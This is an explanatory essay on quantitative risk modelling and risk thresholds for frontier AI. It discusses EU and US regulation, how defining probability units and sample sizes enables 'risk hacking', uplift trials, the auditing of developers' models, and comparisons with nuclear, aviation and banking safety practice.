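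Loosely worded thresholds cause trouble for developers too. Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that, read literally, its threshold for help with new biological weapons would cover "many models already". It said this reading did not match the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording. A risk model could specify how much an AI model's help must raise an attacker's chance of success to meet the threshold.

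In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that developers were doing more risk modelling but mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. They warn that this focus can make thresholds too strict, since criminals may lack access to the system or society may strengthen its defences. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A developer also needs the probability of such harm to compare it with the cost of a safeguard.

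### What the law requires

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories that provide the most advanced models are expected to model risks (Measure 3.3) and estimate them, as well as test capabilities. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts don't agree on what they are. Two developers could therefore both claim to comply, one with a detailed simulation and the other with a written scenario and a rough rating.

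California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks and publish their assessments and safety measures. Jackson and colleagues summarise the relevant risks as those that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This threshold specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms and report critical safety incidents.

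Neither California nor New York has set a common limit on expected harm. Anterola and colleagues note that California can penalise a developer for breaking the developer's own framework, but not for missing a standard that applies to every company. A developer with a lenient framework could comply more easily than one with a strict one. The researchers also point out that thresholds designed for pandemic-scale biological attacks would miss many attacks that kill more than 50 people.

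### How the definition of an event changes the risk

The EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that the probability depends on which event one chooses to measure.

A risk threshold has to specify the unit, as the US aviation rule does when it limits failures per flight hour. If an AI system causes harm in one of every million conversations and holds 5 million conversations a year, the chance that a particular conversation causes harm is 0.0001 percent, but the chance that at least one does during the year is over 99 percent. Both figures are correct, but a company that wants a low risk rating would prefer the first. Risk models also need to specify the unit, since SaferAI estimates harm per year and Srivastava's R-BED framework estimates loss per use.

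A company could also benefit from collecting little evidence. If it examines only 100 conversations and finds no harm, it could report a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues call such choices "risk hacking". One remedy is to use the upper end of a confidence interval, which is about 3 percent after 100 harmless conversations and 0.3 percent after 1,000, so the company has a reason to examine more. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability.

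The way a regulator combines probability and severity also affects which systems it examines. Suppose one system has a one in 100,000 chance of causing €1 billion in harm, and another has a 50 percent chance of causing €100,000. Their expected harms are €10,000 and €50,000. A regulator that examines every system with expected harm above €20,000 would examine only the second, while one that starts with severity and examines every system that could cause more than €100 million in harm would examine only the first.

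Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies the severity-first approach, combined with a weighing of the system's purpose and the costs of regulation. Their argument concerns how the Act classifies AI systems, including those used for emotion recognition at work. Some of the rights the Act protects have no natural price in euros, and for these they suggest ranking harms by how seriously they interfere with the right. Such a ranking can support a legal judgement, but multiplying it by a probability does not give expected harm.

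### The case for using risk models

Publishing a risk model's inputs makes its weaknesses easier to find. Anterola and colleagues list all of their inputs, so readers can see that the model gives a very high estimate even for a system that fails the hacking test. Readers can also calculate what happens if existing attackers benefit from AI.

A common unit can also help developers decide how to spend their safety budgets. Koessler and colleagues point out that setting a separate threshold for each capability may unintentionally allow much more risk from one than from another. If a developer could spend $1 million to prevent either $5 million of expected harm from ransomware or $2 million from fraud, estimates in dollars would show that preventing ransomware is the better choice, provided that their relative sizes are about right.

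Comparing cyber attacks with epidemics is harder, because it requires putting a dollar value on a human life. Righetti's comparison of 12,000 deaths with $100 billion implies about $8.3 million per death. At half that value, the same deaths would equal $50 billion, and a $75 billion cyber attack would count as the greater harm. Anterola and colleagues measure biological harm in casualties partly to avoid this conversion.

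Risk models can help evaluators choose better tests even without producing a reliable overall estimate. Mapping the biological chain shows that evaluators have several tests for planning but few for the physical stages, so another planning test would probably add little. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that building a risk model is useful before anyone adds numbers, because it reveals which evidence is missing and which steps limit an attack.

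### Objections and replies

An exact threshold can give weak evidence too much influence. Before running trials of how much its AI systems helped people write protocols for biological weapons, Anthropic set an uplift of 2 as a warning level. The result was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues note that both results come from small samples and that Anthropic reported no confidence intervals. The true uplift for Opus 4.5 could easily have been on either side of 2.

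A developer can reduce this problem by reporting the chance that harm exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is $10 million a year, and the median estimate is $7.7 million, with a 90 percent range from $2 million to $30 million. If the uncertainty is lognormal, there is a 38 percent chance that the harm exceeds the limit, even though the median is below it. Someone still has to decide whether 38 percent is acceptable, and the range itself may be wrong.

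A more serious objection is that developers can choose numbers that justify a release. In the running example, AI raises yearly harm from $10 million to $27 million. If a developer lowers its estimate of each of the four factors with AI by 10 percent, total harm falls to $17.7 million, and the harm added by AI falls from $17 million to $7.7 million. Each change would look reasonable to a reviewer, but together they bring the added harm below a $10 million limit. Koessler and colleagues recognise that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce low estimates, although setting the limit in advance at least stops companies from adjusting it afterwards.

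Developers can influence the results of capability tests too. On the simulated corporate attack, AI systems' progress rose by up to 59 percent when testers raised the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. A developer that tested with the smaller budget would get a lower score. Developers can limit this influence in both capability tests and risk models by setting the method before they know the results and letting someone else check it. This is harder for a risk model, because it has more inputs and many of them are judgements.

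*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that call for democratic deliberation. It also argues that these groups have replaced established safety methods with poorly defined alternatives, which could weaken standards for military AI. A risk model can add to this problem if it makes a choice about acceptable deaths look like a technical result.

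Defenders of risk thresholds largely agree that how much risk to accept is a political choice. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits and mention public consultation as one way to do it. Touzet and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to policymakers. Defenders can also argue that capability thresholds involve the same choice less visibly, since any company that releases a system accepts some risk. But this argument is convincing only if governments set the limits, and for now developers set their own.

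Better estimates would not end arguments about release. GovAI's survey respondents disagreed on release policy, and two people who expect the same harm can reasonably differ on how much benefit would justify it. SaferAI also advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers. These are stronger reasons to avoid automatic rules than to stop using risk models as one source of advice.

SaferAI's and GovAI's studies collected risk estimates but did not measure whether seeing them improves people's decisions. The closest evidence is that some forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study lowered their estimates of outbreak risk after learning the results of the laboratory trial, but they did not have to act on their new estimates. Researchers could test directly whether a risk model improves decisions by giving two groups of officials the same capability results for a simulated world, giving only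 one group the model, and comparing how much harm each group's safeguards prevent. Such a test would be cheap compared with a laboratory trial, but the researchers would have to decide how the simulated world works, and a risk model built on the same assumptions would have an unfair advantage.

### What other industries do

Other industries offer indirect evidence. Touzet and colleagues reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and credit risk modelling with some of the safety improvement in nuclear power and aviation. It is hard to tell how much modelling contributed, because equipment, training and rules also affect safety.

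None of the five industries relies on probabilities alone. Nuclear regulators also require operators to show that a plant would survive certain severe accidents, such as the break of a major coolant pipe, under pessimistic assumptions. The plant either passes or fails, however unlikely the accident is. Aircraft makers must similarly show that a plane can still climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off.

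Banks combine estimates of likely losses with stress tests, in which regulators specify a severe event. They also measure extreme losses separately. For example, a bank might calculate that it has a 95 percent chance of losing no more than $1 million in a day, then estimate its average loss on the other 5 percent of days. Developers could do the same for AI risks.

Fixed requirements are harder to meet in AI because developers can't derive a system's behaviour from its design, as aircraft engineers largely can. A developer can show that a safeguard withstood every attack in a test, but not that it will withstand other attacks. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems with provable safety properties. Until such systems exist, a pass-or-fail test provides much weaker assurance for AI than for aircraft.

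### Who should build and audit the models

Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators require developers to model the risks of their systems. Independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare them with predetermined limits before allowing deployment. Developers know most about their own systems and safeguards, but they have the strongest reasons to report low risk.

At a workshop that Jackson and colleagues organised, some participants similarly wanted developers to produce at least a basic risk model, which outside evaluators would then challenge or extend with their own information. Participants warned against letting an organisation sell services to a developer and later audit it. The same principle would prevent SaferAI from auditing risk models it had helped build. Jackson and colleagues also suggest studying whether auditors should be assigned at random, so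 that a developer can't pick a friendly one.

Auditors need details that could also help attackers. A published risk model might show criminals which step of an attack is easiest to improve with AI. Workshop participants therefore favoured several levels of disclosure, with general findings made public and sensitive scenarios or values shared only with trusted technical bodies. They thought a risk model's structure would often be more useful to share than its exact values, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. But an auditor who saw only the structure could not detect errors in the values, such as four factors that were each 10 percent too low.

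Companies may also keep quiet about a dangerous scenario if disclosing it could lead to a lawsuit. Participants suggested legal protection for those who report risks in good faith before they have a solution. They also wanted a neutral organisation to collect reports, as NASA does for aviation because airlines hesitated to share data with their regulator. Such reports could supply evidence that current risk models lack on misuse and on accidents with AI agents.

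If several groups build different risk models, someone has to compare them. Participants considered a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses independently developed climate models. Jackson and colleagues caution that governments have pressured the panel during its consensus process and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. AI companies and governments would have similar reasons to prefer low risk estimates. A smaller expert body might work faster, but it could struggle to win public trust or get information from developers.

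Jackson and colleagues expect that limits fixed in advance will require simpler and more repeatable risk models than exploratory research does. An auditor can check a chain of four factors, each with a published source, far more easily than a network with dozens of expert estimates, even if the network describes the attack more realistically.
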